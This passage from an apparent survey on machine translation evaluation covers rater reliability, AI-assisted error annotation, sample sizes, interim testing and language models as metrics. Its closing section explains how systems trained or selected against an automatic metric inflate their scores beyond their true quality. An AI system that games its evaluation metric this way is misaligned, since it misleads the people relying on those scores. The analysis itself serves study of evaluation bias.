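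Raters left 12.8% of the planted errors unchanged for Chinese to English and 24.8% for English to German. Riley and colleagues had expected them to leave almost none. A few raters accounted for many of the unchanged errors, including one English-to-German rater who left 78.8%. The median rater left 8.8% for Chinese to English and 13.5% for English to German.

These rates matter most when one system gets more false marks than another. Suppose a program wrongly marks a major error, worth 5 points, in one of every ten of system A's segments and in none of system B's. If reviewers keep 12.8% of these marks, A loses an average of 0.064 points per segment, and if they keep 24.8%, it loses 0.124. Two of the best German systems in the 2021 scores were 0.08 points apart.

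Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real false marks. A random error category on a random word often makes no sense, while a language model's false marks tend to be plausible, such as one on a slightly unusual phrase. Reviewers may therefore keep more of a program's false marks than the test suggests.

An older study of grammar annotation suggests that people who correct existing labels are biased toward them. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016), trained students labeled the grammar of 360 sentences. For each sentence, one student worked from scratch and another reviewed the result, while two more students each corrected the output of a different program. The two programs were equally accurate when measured against the labels made from scratch, but when the comparison used labels made by correcting one program's output, that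 program scored 3.9 percentage points higher than the other on average. Judges who did not know the source of the labels preferred the version made from scratch in 57% to 64% of disagreements.

### Starting from a program's marks

A program's marks cost almost nothing, so a single human pass over them is cheaper than two human passes. Zouhar and colleagues tested this with ESA in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, using English-to-German translations by 13 systems from the 2023 campaign. GEMBA marked the errors, and professional translators corrected the marks before giving their scores. The two studies give different pictures of how raters use this help:

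| | ESA (Zouhar and colleagues) | MQM (Riley and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Raters working from scratch | 0.45 marks per segment | 2.7 times as many marks as the programs |
| The program alone | 1.51 marks per segment | |
| Raters correcting the program's marks | 1.63 marks per segment | 2.5 to 2.8 times as many marks as the programs |
| Time saved per segment | 10% (58 to 52 seconds) | 12% for Chinese to English, 2% for English to German |

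Zouhar's raters ended up with about as many marks as the program had made, while Riley's experts ended up with about as many as they had marked from scratch. The difference probably arises because raters in the ESA study marked very little on their own, so the program supplied most of their marks. This also explains why the time per marked error fell by more than half while the time per segment fell by only a tenth.

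The program's marks also lowered the average ESA score from 81.8 to 76.7. Zouhar and colleagues think this may be because the marks draw attention to a translation's faults.

They looked for signs that raters were accepting the program's marks without checking them, and found that raters edited as many marks at the end of the work as at the beginning. As a test, they also damaged some translations and left the damage unmarked. Raters who saw the program's marks found the damaged part in 71% of cases, compared with 56% for raters working alone. However, they scored the damaged version lower than the original in only 76% of cases, compared with 86% for raters working alone. Raters accepted 84% of the program's marks in the document just before such a test and 73% in the one just after, apparently because they had noticed the program's mistake and become more careful.

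### Quality after an automatic first pass

Riley and colleagues judged the automatic first pass by how closely a rater who started from it agreed with other people's reviewed ratings. The table shows agreement with ratings that one of the other two raters made and the other reviewed.

| The remaining rater's work | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Rated from scratch | 0.530 | 0.579 |
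| Corrected a program's marks | 0.552 | 0.630 |
| Reviewed their own marks | 0.553 | 0.641 |

By this test, correcting a program's marks was nearly as good as reviewing one's own, even though it takes one human pass instead of two. But the raters who corrected the program's marks had already rated the same translations from scratch in the first round, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a second look from the effect of the program. When the researchers used self-reviewed ratings as the standard, the program's marks helped for English to German (0.598 to 0.632) but hardly at all for Chinese to English (0.528 to 0.530).

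Zouhar and colleagues also compared their raters' scores with those of a separate high-quality MQM evaluation. Segment scores given with the program's help matched it more closely than ordinary ESA scores did. The program's help also raised the correlation between two raters' scores from 0.376 to 0.533. Part of that gain may reflect the program's consistency, because both raters started from the same marks.

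The same problem affects their estimate that 2,000 assisted ratings rank systems as reliably as 2,500 ordinary ones. They based it on how often a small sample of segments puts systems in the same order as the full set. With ten segments, assisted ESA matched the full order for 84.4% of system pairs and ordinary ESA for 81.9%. GEMBA by itself reached 85.7%, because this measure rewards consistency, even when a program consistently makes the same mistakes.

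Close comparisons depend heavily on minor errors, which programs are bad at finding. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* used MQM data from the 2023 campaign to measure how well the marks of four language models overlapped with those of human raters. For major errors, the models scored 0.31 to 0.43, and a second human rater scored 0.45. For minor errors, the models scored only 0.12 to 0.17, while the second human rater scored 0.33.

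A program may also favour particular systems. GEMBA runs on GPT-4, which was also one of the systems in Zouhar's test. Both GEMBA alone and the raters it assisted ranked GPT-4 first. Song and colleagues had professional raters judge German news translations from the same campaign without a program's help. These raters put the online service ONLINE-W ahead of GPT-4 in all three settings, though the lead was significant in only one. The texts were not identical, so this doesn't prove a bias. Zouhar and colleagues recommend generating the marks with two different language models. They also advise against using assisted ratings to test automatic metrics, because the ratings would favour the metric that made the marks.

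In Berzak's study, when both grammar programs gave the same label and a reviewer accepted it, judges preferred the human-made alternative in only 52% to 58% of cases. When only one program gave the label, they preferred the human-made one in 74% to 85%. These results suggest that a team could show raters only the error marks that two unrelated programs share, but nobody in these studies tried this for translation.

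### Skipping translations without marks

Zouhar and colleagues found that skipping some translations altogether would save more. GEMBA marked no errors in 23.8% of the translations. Raters also marked none in 88% of these and gave them an average score of 95. When they replaced those scores with 100, only one of the 78 pairs of systems changed order. Skipping these translations would cut the cost by almost a quarter.

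The filter fails if the program misses a whole type of error. Human raters gave a score of zero to the 2025 translations into Egyptian Arabic that were in the wrong variety of Arabic. The language models in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* gave them high scores, although the models' instructions also called for zero. A filter built on such a model could pass many of these translations as perfect.

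### Other reasons for higher agreement

Riley and colleagues treat the rise in agreement as evidence of better ratings. Shared marks cannot explain their main result, because they compared ratings by different people who had started from different marks. Berzak and colleagues saw a similar effect when separate reviewers corrected two separate sets of labels. Agreement on the full grammatical analysis rose from 88.3% to 90.3%.

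Part of the rise in overlap could come from raters marking more text. If two raters each marked a random 10% of the text, their overlap score would be about 0.10. If each marked a random 13.4% after a review, the score would be about 0.13, though neither rater had become more accurate.

More marks also mean fewer ties, which changes how often raters agree by chance. If two raters judge at random and each ties a share t of the pairs, they agree on t² + (1 − t)²/2 of them on average. That is 33% when they tie a third of the pairs, 37.5% when they tie half and 41.5% when they tie a tenth. Depending on the initial share of ties, having fewer could raise or lower agreement by a few points, as much as the whole Chinese-to-English gain. Riley and colleagues do not report the number of ties.

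The raters had also seen the translations before, so they may have noticed more on a second reading or become more consistent with practice, even with no marks on the screen. A group that rated the same translations again from scratch would have shown how much the marks contributed.

Finally, a rating that one person makes and another corrects combines two people's judgement. Averaging two independent ratings does too, and it raises agreement. If any two raters' scores correlate at 0.4, the average of two raters' scores correlates at about 0.48 with a third rater's. Riley and colleagues did not compare reviewed ratings with such averages, although they had three independent ratings of every translation.

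The researchers also did not test whether reviewed ratings separate close systems better, which was the reason for the experiment. Higher agreement does not guarantee better separation, since side-by-side MQM raised agreement in Song's study without separating more systems. The existing data has at least 13 systems per language pair, so the researchers could count how many pairs of systems differ significantly according to one rating, the average of two ratings, and one reviewed rating. To check the marks themselves, they could follow Berzak and have an expert judge those that reviewers deleted or added, without telling the expert where each mark came from.

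### A second pass or more texts

A review takes time that raters could spend on new texts. Riley and colleagues do not report how long raters took to review human marks, but correcting a program's marks took 88% to 98% of the time needed to rate from scratch. Reviewing human marks probably also takes nearly as long as a first rating.

The earlier example of random errors gives an idea of the trade-off. There, an evaluation needed about 353 segments to separate systems with 1.0 and 0.8 marked errors per segment. Suppose those are the counts after one rater has reviewed another's marks. In the Chinese-to-English data, 134 marks after such a review correspond to 100 before it, so the unreviewed counts would be about 0.75 and 0.60. How many segments the unreviewed ratings would need depends on whether the marks that reviewers deleted were really false:

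| Assumption | Segments needed without review | Segments needed with review | Passes without review | Passes with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deleted marks were as good as the others | 473 | 353 | 473 | 706 |
| All deleted marks were false and fell equally on both systems | 848 | 353 | 848 | 706 |

On the first assumption, the team gains more from rating more texts than from reviewing ratings, unless a review takes less than about a third as much work as a first rating. On the second, review saves about a sixth of the work. The same calculation for English to German gives 755 passes without review and 706 with it, so even there the saving is small. The second assumption is also optimistic, since reviewers kept some planted errors and deleted about a tenth of their own marks.

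Differences between texts are another argument against reviewing, because only rating more texts can average them out. Riley and colleagues' earlier advice to rate more documents once instead of fewer documents twice supports this argument. But they tested independent second ratings, not reviews, so their result does not settle the question.

A review is more attractive when a team has run out of suitable texts, or when raters consistently overlook a type of error that a reviewer would notice. It is also useful for data used to test automatic metrics, since a metric would be penalised for finding an error that the raters missed. Riley and colleagues recommend reviewed human ratings for this purpose.

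A team could also review only the ratings that look doubtful. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, two rounds of human MQM scores for English to Hindi and English to Thai agreed little or not at all, while scores from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched one round much better than the other. The researchers propose using such differences to flag a round for checking. But the round that matches the model's scores is not necessarily the better one, because its raters may have used a language model.

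## How many ratings to collect and when to stop

A team has to decide how many ratings to buy before a review can improve them. It can calculate that number with the sample-size formula only if it knows how much scores vary and how large a difference to expect between systems. Teams often have to guess both, and a wrong guess can waste most of the budget.

### What 1,200 ratings can detect

Wei and colleagues studied 4,004 comparisons that Microsoft had run over two years to choose between translation systems. Raters typically gave each system about 600 Direct Assessment scores, or 1,200 per comparison. The researchers wanted to know the smallest gap that an evaluation of this size reliably detects, called the minimum detectable effect.

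For each language pair, they sorted the comparisons by the size of the observed gap and looked for the point above which at least 95% were significant.

| Language pair | Smallest gap reliably detected | Median gap between systems |
|---|---|---|
| English to French | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| English to German | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Italian to English | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Chinese to English | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| German to English | 1.9 | 0.6 |
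| Japanese to English | 2.9 | 3.2 |

Of the ten language pairs with the most comparisons, only Japanese to English had a median gap larger than the smallest detectable gap. Most of Microsoft's ratings therefore went into comparisons that ended in ties.

The detectable gaps in the table are probably too small. An observed gap includes noise, and a gap that looks large by luck is also more likely to be significant. A true gap of 3.8 points will sometimes be measured as 2 points and go undetected, so the chance of detecting it is below 95%.

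Wei and colleagues also simulated how many ratings it would take to detect smaller gaps. For four language pairs, a 1-point gap took between 2,184 and 3,434 ratings, about two to three times what Microsoft had collected. A half-point gap took between 7,494 and 12,498. This growth is close to the fourfold increase that the sample-size formula predicts when the gap halves, although the researchers call it exponential.

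Even these figures are optimistic. In the simulation, 404 ratings were enough to detect a 3-point gap in English-to-French translation, but Microsoft's real comparisons did not reliably detect gaps below 3.8 points with 1,200 ratings. Because the number of ratings needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, detecting the median gap of 1.2 points would take about ten times as many, or 12,000 ratings.

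### What an automatic metric can save

A team could try to get more out of the same ratings with an automatic metric, which can predict some of the real differences between translations but none of the rater noise. Wei and colleagues estimated how much of the variation a metric could predict at best.

| Ratings | Standard deviation | Share of variance from real differences in quality |
|---|---|---|
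| Crowd workers, into English, WMT 2021 | 29.4 | 23% |
| Professionals, Chinese to English | 26.1 | 10% |
| Professionals, English to German | 26.5 | 53% |

A perfect metric would remove all of the variance in the last column, and the team could then do with 23%, 10% or 53% fewer ratings. Real metrics remove less. Wei and colleagues put the usual gain at about 1.2 times as much information per rating, when most comparisons needed 2 to 10 times as much. (Their table gives a gain of more than four times for a perfect metric from English to German, but their formula gives 2.1.)

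A team can also use an automatic metric to help choose which texts to send to raters. Suppose it has 1,000 translated segments and can pay for 200 ratings. It sorts the segments by automatic score into five groups of 200, from worst to best, and sends raters 40 random segments from each. A purely random sample might by chance contain 60 segments from the worst group and make the system look worse than it is. Sampling equally from each group, called stratified sampling, prevents this.

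Stratified sampling is mathematically a special case of the correction that Wei and colleagues analysed, so the same limit applies. Saldías Fuentes and colleagues tested methods of this kind in *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2022), and Wei and colleagues say the practical results from that paper fit the estimate of about 1.2.

### Correcting the metric's average

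Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply the idea directly to the gap between two systems. They call the method prediction-powered evaluation, and it works as follows:

1. Both systems translate a large set of texts, and a metric scores every translation.
2. Raters score both systems' translations of a small random part of the texts.
3. The team calculates the gap between the two systems on each text, once from the metric's scores and, where they exist, once from the raters' scores.
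4. It combines the averages of these gaps into one estimate:

estimated gap = λ × (metric gap on unrated texts) + (human gap on rated texts − λ × metric gap on rated texts)

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the metric counts. If λ is 0, only the human ratings count.

Suppose raters score the new system 2.5 points higher on the rated texts. The metric scores it 5 points higher on those texts but only 4 points higher on the rest. With λ at 0.5, the estimated gap is 0.5 × 4 + (2.5 − 0.5 × 5) = 2.0 points. This is lower than the raters' 2.5 points because the rated texts happened to favor the new system.

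A metric that favours one system does not bias the result. If the metric gave the new system 10 extra points on every text, both metric gaps would rise by 10 and the estimate would stay at 2.0. The metric affects only the precision. Gao and colleagues derive the λ that gives the highest precision. This λ rises with the covariance between the raters' gaps and the metric's gaps, and the team estimates it from the rated texts.

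At the best λ, the share of ratings saved is about the square of the correlation between the raters' and the metric's gaps. The last column applies this to a 1-point gap with a standard deviation (SD) of 15, which takes 1,766 segments to detect without a metric.

| Correlation | Ratings saved | Segments that raters must score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 1,748 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 1,607 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1,325 |
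| 0.7 | 49% | 901 |

These savings require far more unrated texts than rated ones. If the two sets are the same size, the gain in precision is halved. Even a metric that is negatively correlated with human ratings reduces the number of ratings needed, because the formula squares the correlation.

Rater noise limits the savings here too. In an earlier example, an SD of 15 combined 9 points from real differences with 12 from noise. A perfect metric would have a correlation of only 0.6 with the raters' gaps and save 36% of the ratings. If the two systems were more alike and real differences contributed only 5 points, the SD would be 13 and a perfect metric would save 15%. The method therefore tends to save the least on close comparisons, which need the most ratings.

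Gao and colleagues tested the method on six WMT datasets and found that it generally works better when raters score both systems on the same texts. They also propose ranking metrics by their average saving across all pairs of systems in a campaign. That average mixes easy and close comparisons, so a team choosing between two versions should calculate the correlation for its own pair, which it can do after the first batch of ratings.

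### Testing partway through

Wei and colleagues concluded that only more ratings would bring a clear gain, and that teams should spend them where they can change the result. They recommend interim testing, in which a team tests the scores while it is still collecting them. With two looks at the data and a budget of 1,200 ratings, a team would proceed like this:

1. Collect 600 ratings and run the significance test.
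2. If p is below 0.029, declare a winner and stop.
3. If p is above 0.5, stop without a winner. Statisticians call this stopping for futility.
4. Otherwise, collect the other 600 ratings and test all 1,200, again with a threshold of 0.029.

Suppose a team compares three pairs of systems this way. After 600 ratings each, the first pair has a p-value of 0.004 and the second has 0.71, so the team stops rating both. The third has 0.12, so the team collects the full 1,200. This takes 2,400 ratings instead of 3,600, and the team can use the other 1,200 to enlarge the samples for borderline pairs.

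The threshold is stricter than the usual 0.05 because each look at the data is another chance for noise to produce a false winner. If two versions are equally good, testing at 5% after 600 ratings and again after 1,200 raises the chance of a false winner from 5% to about 8.3%. The chance is less than 10% because the second test includes the first 600 ratings. The Pocock correction brings the total back to 5% by using a threshold of 0.029 at both looks. For three looks, the threshold is 0.0221.

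The stricter threshold reduces power somewhat. If an ordinary test on 1,200 ratings would detect a gap 80% of the time, two looks at 0.029 without the futility rule would detect it about 76% of the time. But the team could stop at the halfway point in 42% of cases, so it would need only about 950 ratings on average. Adding the futility rule would end another 9% of these evaluations halfway, even though the gap is real.

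Wei and colleagues simulated the procedure with three looks by drawing scores at random from Microsoft's comparisons, 1,000 times for each pair of systems. Interim testing needed an average of 990 ratings to match the power of an ordinary test with 1,200, or 18% fewer. With a budget three times as large, the reduction was 27%.

The researchers also planned for up to 2,300 ratings per pair with the futility rule. They again collected about 1,200 on average, but power rose for pairs with moderate or large gaps and fell for pairs with the smallest gaps.

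The savings depend on the mix of comparisons, because a team stops early mainly on pairs with very large or very small gaps. A team that tests only borderline improvements would save less. The simulation probably overstates how many gaps are large, because it treats each observed gap, including its noise, as the true gap.

Early stopping also exaggerates the winner's lead. With an SD of 15 and 400 planned segments, a version can win after the first 200 only if it leads by at least 2.3 points. A true 1-point gain that passes at this stage therefore looks more than twice as large as it is. The team should use the early result to choose a version, but measure the gain on new texts.

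The calculation assumes that the first batch is representative. If raters score the news texts first and the fiction later, the system that leads early may be better only at news. The team should shuffle the documents beforehand, give every batch a similar mix of raters, and decide in advance how many times to check the results.

### Spending more on the leading systems

The interim testing that Wei and colleagues describe compares two systems at a time. A campaign with 20 systems has 190 pairs, and its organisers mostly care about the best few. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the scores collected so far to choose which system raters score next.

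In their simplest rule, raters first score every system on the same five texts. At each later step, a program ranks the systems by their average scores so far and picks one at random, with a probability proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so the first-ranked system is twice as likely to be picked as the second and ten times as likely as the tenth. Raters then score the chosen system on the next text in a fixed list.

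Suppose 20 systems share a budget of 2,000 ratings, the SD of the difference between any two is 15, and the ranking stays the same throughout. The last two columns show the smallest gap the campaign can detect with 80% power.

| Systems compared | Texts in common, equal shares | Texts in common, 1/rank | Detectable gap, equal shares | Detectable gap, 1/rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 100 | 269 | 4.2 points | 2.6 points |
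| Tenth and eleventh | 100 | 53 | 4.2 points | 5.8 points |

Zouhar and colleagues prove that this rule is the best one if mistakes are weighted by 1/rank², so that those near the top of the ranking matter most, and all systems' scores vary equally. In real campaigns, some systems' scores vary more than others'. A more elaborate rule calculates which system's next rating would make the ranking most certain, to avoid wasting ratings on a leader that is already far ahead. In the researchers' tests, it did no better than the simple rule.

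They tested the rules on past ratings from 37 WMT evaluations between 2023 and 2025, which averaged 15 systems and 570 texts each. They compared the system ranking from part of the ratings with the ranking from all of them, using a version of Kendall's tau that gives most weight to the top places. They also varied the order of the texts, which let them use human ratings to test the value of hard texts.

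| Order of the texts | Equal shares | 1/rank, plain averages | 1/rank, adjusted for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.924 | 0.951 | 0.950 |
| Easiest first | 0.873 | 0.849 | 0.903 |
| Hardest first | 0.928 | 0.939 | 0.951 |
| Hardest per minute of rating time first | 0.942 | 0.949 | 0.962 |

Starting with the hardest texts barely improved the ranking of systems when rating effort was split equally among them. Prioritizing texts by difficulty divided by rating time helped more, which supports the earlier concern that hard texts take more time to rate because they are longer.

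The last column corrects for systems stopping at different points in a list sorted by difficulty. Suppose raters give system A 62, 72, 90 and 92 on four texts, hardest first, but score system B only on the first two and give it 60 and 70. The plain averages are 79 and 65, although B trails by only 2 points on each text they share. The researchers' correction treats each score as the sum of the system's quality, the text's difficulty and noise. It fills in B's missing scores as 88 and 90, which raises B's average to 77.

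The test favours the new rules somewhat. The rules collect most or all of the available ratings for the top systems, and the reference ranking uses those same ratings, so the averages for the top systems are bound to match. The advantage might be smaller with fresh ratings. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge that raters may also become stricter as they see better and better translations.

### WMT's 2026 campaign

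WMT used dynamic sampling with human raters in 2026, according to a footnote in the same paper, which doesn't name the exact rule.

In *WMT26 General MT shared task*, a March message to participants, Kocmi (2026) announced that raters would score all systems, not just a selection made by automatic metrics as in 2025. WMT reserved the right to drop obviously broken systems and decided not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking.

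Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, analysed the ratings WMT released. They had entered the campaign with PseudoRef, a system that mostly uses automatic scores to pick the best of up to 26 machine translations of each document. The release covers 23 evaluations and 48 systems, with 102,060 rated items and 561,481 marked errors. That is 5.5 errors per item, while PseudoRef averaged 1.58 per segment. An item therefore probably covers several translations shown together, and the number of items is not comparable with the number of ratings in earlier years.

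PseudoRef's rank depended heavily on how Kanojia and colleagues averaged its scores. Averaging over segments gave it 75.8 points and 13th place among 44 systems. Averaging within each document first, and then over documents, gave it 67.4 points and 20th place. The two methods weight the types of text very differently:

| Type of text | Share of segments | Share of documents | PseudoRef's average per segment |
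|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 24% | 3% | 86.8 |
| News | 28% | 8% | 82.6 |
| Social media | 28% | 22% | 68.5 |
| Speech | 20% | 66% | 63.2 |

Each speech transcript counted as a single segment, while a software document could have up to 37. Machine translations corrected by people rose from eighth place to second. Human translations made from scratch ranked first under both methods.

When Kanojia and colleagues resampled the segments to estimate the effect of chance, PseudoRef's rank stayed between 11th and 15th in 95% of the samples. Changing the type of average moved its rank further than that, and collecting more ratings would not show which average is right. A team should therefore decide before collecting ratings whether it wants to know the quality of a typical segment or a typical document.

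The same data give a more realistic estimate of how much scores vary. On 1,363 segments translated from scratch by humans, PseudoRef scored 5.7 points below the human translation (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 7.0), which implies an SD of about 24 points for the per-segment difference. The same calculation for the corrected machine translations gives about 27. Two versions of one system should differ less than a machine and a human do, so the SD of their difference is probably lower. The table shows how many segments are needed for 80% power at both ends of a plausible range of SDs.

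| True gap | SD of 15 | SD of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 196 | 545 |
| 2 points | 442 | 1,227 |
| 1 point | 1,766 | 4,906 |

Each system in WMT's 2025 campaign got 400 segment ratings. An evaluation of that size could reliably detect a gap of 2.1 points between systems if the standard deviation is 15, or 3.5 points if it is 25.

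## Whether automatic scoring can take over

Human evaluations of the usual size can't reliably detect gaps below two or three points, and many real improvements are smaller. An automatic metric can score thousands of translations at little cost, and its scores don't shift during a session as raters' can when they tire or become stricter. But it makes different errors from raters, and whether it can replace them depends on which errors do more harm.

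### Bias and variance

An estimate has high variance if it changes a lot from one sample to the next. It is biased if it tends to be too high or too low however large the sample. Wei and Jia treat human ratings as unbiased but high in variance, and metrics as biased but low in variance. A metric's bias might, for example, give one system extra points on every text because that system's wording resembles the human reference.

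Suppose version A is truly 1 point better than version B, and the per-segment difference in raters' scores has a standard deviation (SD) of 15 points. If raters score 100 segments, the standard error is 1.5 points, and B gets the higher average 25% of the time. If an automatic metric scores 10,000 segments, chance hardly affects the result, but bias still can. A metric that overrates B relative to A by 0.5 points will still almost always score A higher, but one that overrates B by 1.5 points will almost always score B higher, and scoring more text won't correct the error.

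A team usually doesn't know how biased its metric is in a given comparison. Suppose the bias varies across comparisons, with an average of zero and an SD of 1 point. The table shows how often the worse version would score higher.

| | True gap of 1 point | True gap of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Raters, 100 segments | 25% | 2.3% |
| Raters, 225 segments | 16% | 0.1% |
| Raters, 400 segments | 9% | under 0.01% |
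| Metric, unlimited segments | 16% | 0.1% |

This metric is as reliable as 225 rated segments, because at that number the raters' standard error is also 1 point (15 / √225). If the bias SD were 0.5 points, the metric would match 900 segments, and if it were 2 points, only 56. The true gap doesn't change these break-even numbers, but it affects how much they matter. With a gap of 3 points, even 100 rated segments almost always give the right answer. The metric's advantage therefore matters when ratings are few and gaps are small, the two cases Wei and Jia identify.

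They tested the idea on 1,324 pairs of systems from the 2016 to 2019 WMT campaigns. By resampling the ratings many times, they separated errors caused by bias from errors caused by variance. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare a translation's words with those of the reference, would rank 8.6% of the pairs wrongly even with unlimited text. BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with the reference, would get 12.7% wrong. WMT's human evaluations, with about 1,300 to 5,600 ratings per system, got 4.7% wrong. A human evaluation with about 600 ratings per system was only as accurate as BERTScore.

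In these figures, the average of unlimited Direct Assessment ratings counts as the truth. Wei and Jia acknowledge that the raters, many of them crowd workers, may be biased, and Freitag and colleagues later found that less expert raters prefer literal translations. Metrics may also be far more biased on other tasks. On computer-written summaries, Wei and Jia found that even the best metrics would rank about 29% of pairs wrongly, however much text they scored.

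Low variance also makes it easy for metrics to produce significant results. BERTScore showed a significant difference in more than half of the pairs where the human ratings showed none. Those results may still be wrong, because a biased metric's errors also become statistically significant once it has scored enough text.

Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, calculated how large a metric's gap has to be before raters are likely to find a significant difference too:

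| Metric | Gap that is probably significant on the metric's own scores | Gap at which raters probably also find a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4.1, asked for a score from 0 to 100 | 1.5 | 6.1 |

"Probably" means an 80% chance in both columns. Part of the gap between the columns exists because there are too few human ratings to detect some real differences.

### Entering raters in a ranking of metrics

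WMT ranks metrics by how closely they agree with a set of human ratings. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, ranked other sets of human ratings alongside the metrics. They used seven test sets from 2020 to 2024 that several groups of raters had scored, with one set of MQM ratings as the standard. They kept only segments for which no rater had contributed to more than one set, because raters agreeing with themselves would have inflated the human results.

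The table shows how closely each evaluator's ranking of the systems matched the standard's. The measure gives less weight to disagreements about pairs of systems that are too close to tell apart.

| Test set | Other MQM ratings | Simpler human methods | A leading metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2020 | 96.5, 90.4 | 95.6, 85.9 | 86.8 (BLEURT) |
| English to German, 2022 | 94.5, 92.6 | 66.6 | 94.9 (MetricX) |
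| Chinese to English, 2023 | 95.5, 95.2 | 86.3 | 93.2 (GEMBA-MQM) |
| English to Spanish, 2024 | none | 80.1 (ESA) | 86.1 (CometKiwi) |

In 2020, the metric did worse than most of the human ratings. In the later sets, the best metrics matched other MQM raters or came close, and they beat raters who used simpler methods. Metrics also often beat the MQM raters at ranking individual translations of the same segment.

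Proietti and colleagues warn against concluding that metrics now evaluate as well as people. Their 2023 English-to-German set had only 145 segments, and most of its human evaluators ranked in the same group as BLEU, which suggests poor ratings or too little data. The measure for individual translations also favours evaluators that give finely graded scores, which people rarely do.

The tests may also have been too easy. In the 2024 set, a metric that scores only fluency, without using the source text, ranked the systems as well as the ESA raters did. The remaining differences between those systems may therefore have been mostly small differences in fluency.

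### Why agreement does not prove accuracy

If a metric agrees with the raters who set the standard more closely than a second rater does, it is the better evaluator, provided its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. But many metrics learn from earlier WMT ratings and can pick up the raters' habits.

Suppose the standard raters compare 100 pairs of translations. In 80 pairs the better translation is obvious, and they choose it. In the other 20, the smoother translation contains a wrong technical term, which they don't look up, so they choose the wrong translation. A careful second rater and a metric then judge the same pairs:

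| | Correct on the 80 obvious pairs | Correct on the 20 pairs with a wrong term | Agreement with the standard | Truly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful rater | 76 | 19 | 77 | 95 |
| Metric that rewards smooth wording | 72 | 0 | 92 | 72 |

The metric has clearly higher agreement, although it makes more than five times as many mistakes. Proietti and colleagues describe a real case of this problem, in which one metric reached very high agreement after its developers had optimised it to match the particular raters who set the standard.

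A metric can also exceed the agreement between human raters simply because the raters agree so little. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, published in October 2026, compared four language models with professional raters on MQM ratings in 70 language pairs. In pairs that didn't include English, three of the four models agreed with the raters more than the raters agreed with each other, but agreement between the raters was notably low in those pairs.

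On the ESA scores from WMT's 2025 campaign, human raters usually agreed with each other better than the models agreed with them. The comparison covered 44 combinations of language pair and type of text. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the four models, agreed with the raters significantly better than they agreed with each other in eight combinations and significantly worse in 20. Each of the other three models did significantly better in three to six combinations and significantly worse in 23 to 32.

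Almost all the agreement figures, human and automatic, were below an alpha of 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The researchers therefore warn against concluding that models can replace raters because they beat the human agreement figures. They ran two of the four models with reasoning switched off and a third with little reasoning, so stronger setups might do better.

### Language models at WMT 2025

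The 2025 task for automatic metrics used the same translations as the main WMT campaign. Lavie and colleagues tested specially built metrics as well as 12 general-purpose language models, which they simply asked for scores. The table covers the 14 language pairs that had a human reference. Random guessing would put about 50% of the system pairs in the right order.

| Metric | How it works | System pairs in the raters' order | Agreement on translations of one segment |
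|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Language model asked for a score | 84.9% | 48.9% |
| TASER-Ref | Reasoning model that sees the reference | 84.6% | 54.9% |
| Claude 4 | Language model asked for a score | 83.9% | 35.2% |
| chrF | Counts shared character sequences | 78.3% | 55.4% |
| COMET22 | Trained on past human ratings | 70.1% | 53.9% |
| CometKiwi22 | Trained on past human ratings, sees no reference | 51.5% | 48.4% |

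The best language models ranked systems well but individual translations much less well, probably because many of their errors on single segments cancel out in a system's average. They still put about 15% of the system pairs in the opposite order from the raters. Lavie and colleagues could not include a human baseline in this ranking because the second set of ratings arrived too late.

The best language models were also worse than people at locating errors. On a 0% to 100% score for how well two sets of error marks overlap, a second human rater averaged 47% and the best program 13%. The human average depends partly on a few languages in which raters marked whole translations as wrong. Without English to Arabic, Bhojpuri, Maasai and Serbian, the second rater averages about 27% and the program 10%. From English to Chinese, the second rater reached only 12%, and the best program scored almost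 as high.

Programs had more trouble than people in recognising useless translations in the wrong dialect or script. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each evaluator identified translations with a human score below 10. They used an F1 score, which is high only if an evaluator finds most of the bad translations and raises few false alarms. For Serbian, where some systems used Latin letters instead of Cyrillic, the second rater scored 86%, Claude 4 scored 73% and the reference-free version of TASER scored 23%. Lavie and colleagues chose the best cut-off for each metric after seeing the answers, so the programs would probably do worse in practice. For English to Icelandic, which did not have this problem, some metrics did slightly better than the second rater.

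### Systems that learn to please the metric

Shy-hunyuan-MT led the automatic ranking in 2025 but not the human one. It had been trained with metrics from the same families as those used in the automatic ranking.

Such training can inflate a metric's scores even if the metric is fairly good. Suppose a system produces 100 candidate translations of a sentence and keeps the one with the highest metric score. The candidates' true quality and the metric's errors each have an SD of 5 points, so the scores have an SD of 7.1. The best of 100 scores is typically about 2.5 SDs above the average, or 17.7 points. Quality and error contribute equally, so only 8.9 of those points are a real improvement.

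A competing system that never used the metric is truly 12 points above the same average, and the metric also scores it about 12 points above. The metric therefore scores the first system 5.7 points higher than the competitor, although the first system's translations are 3.1 points worse.

For an ordinary system, many of a metric's errors on single segments would cancel out in the average. They don't cancel out when a system uses the metric to choose its translations, because this favours the translations that the metric overrates. The resulting bias in favour of that system can't be removed by using a larger test set. Training with the metric as a reward has a similar effect, since it reinforces anything that raises the score. The system does improve, but by less than its score suggests.

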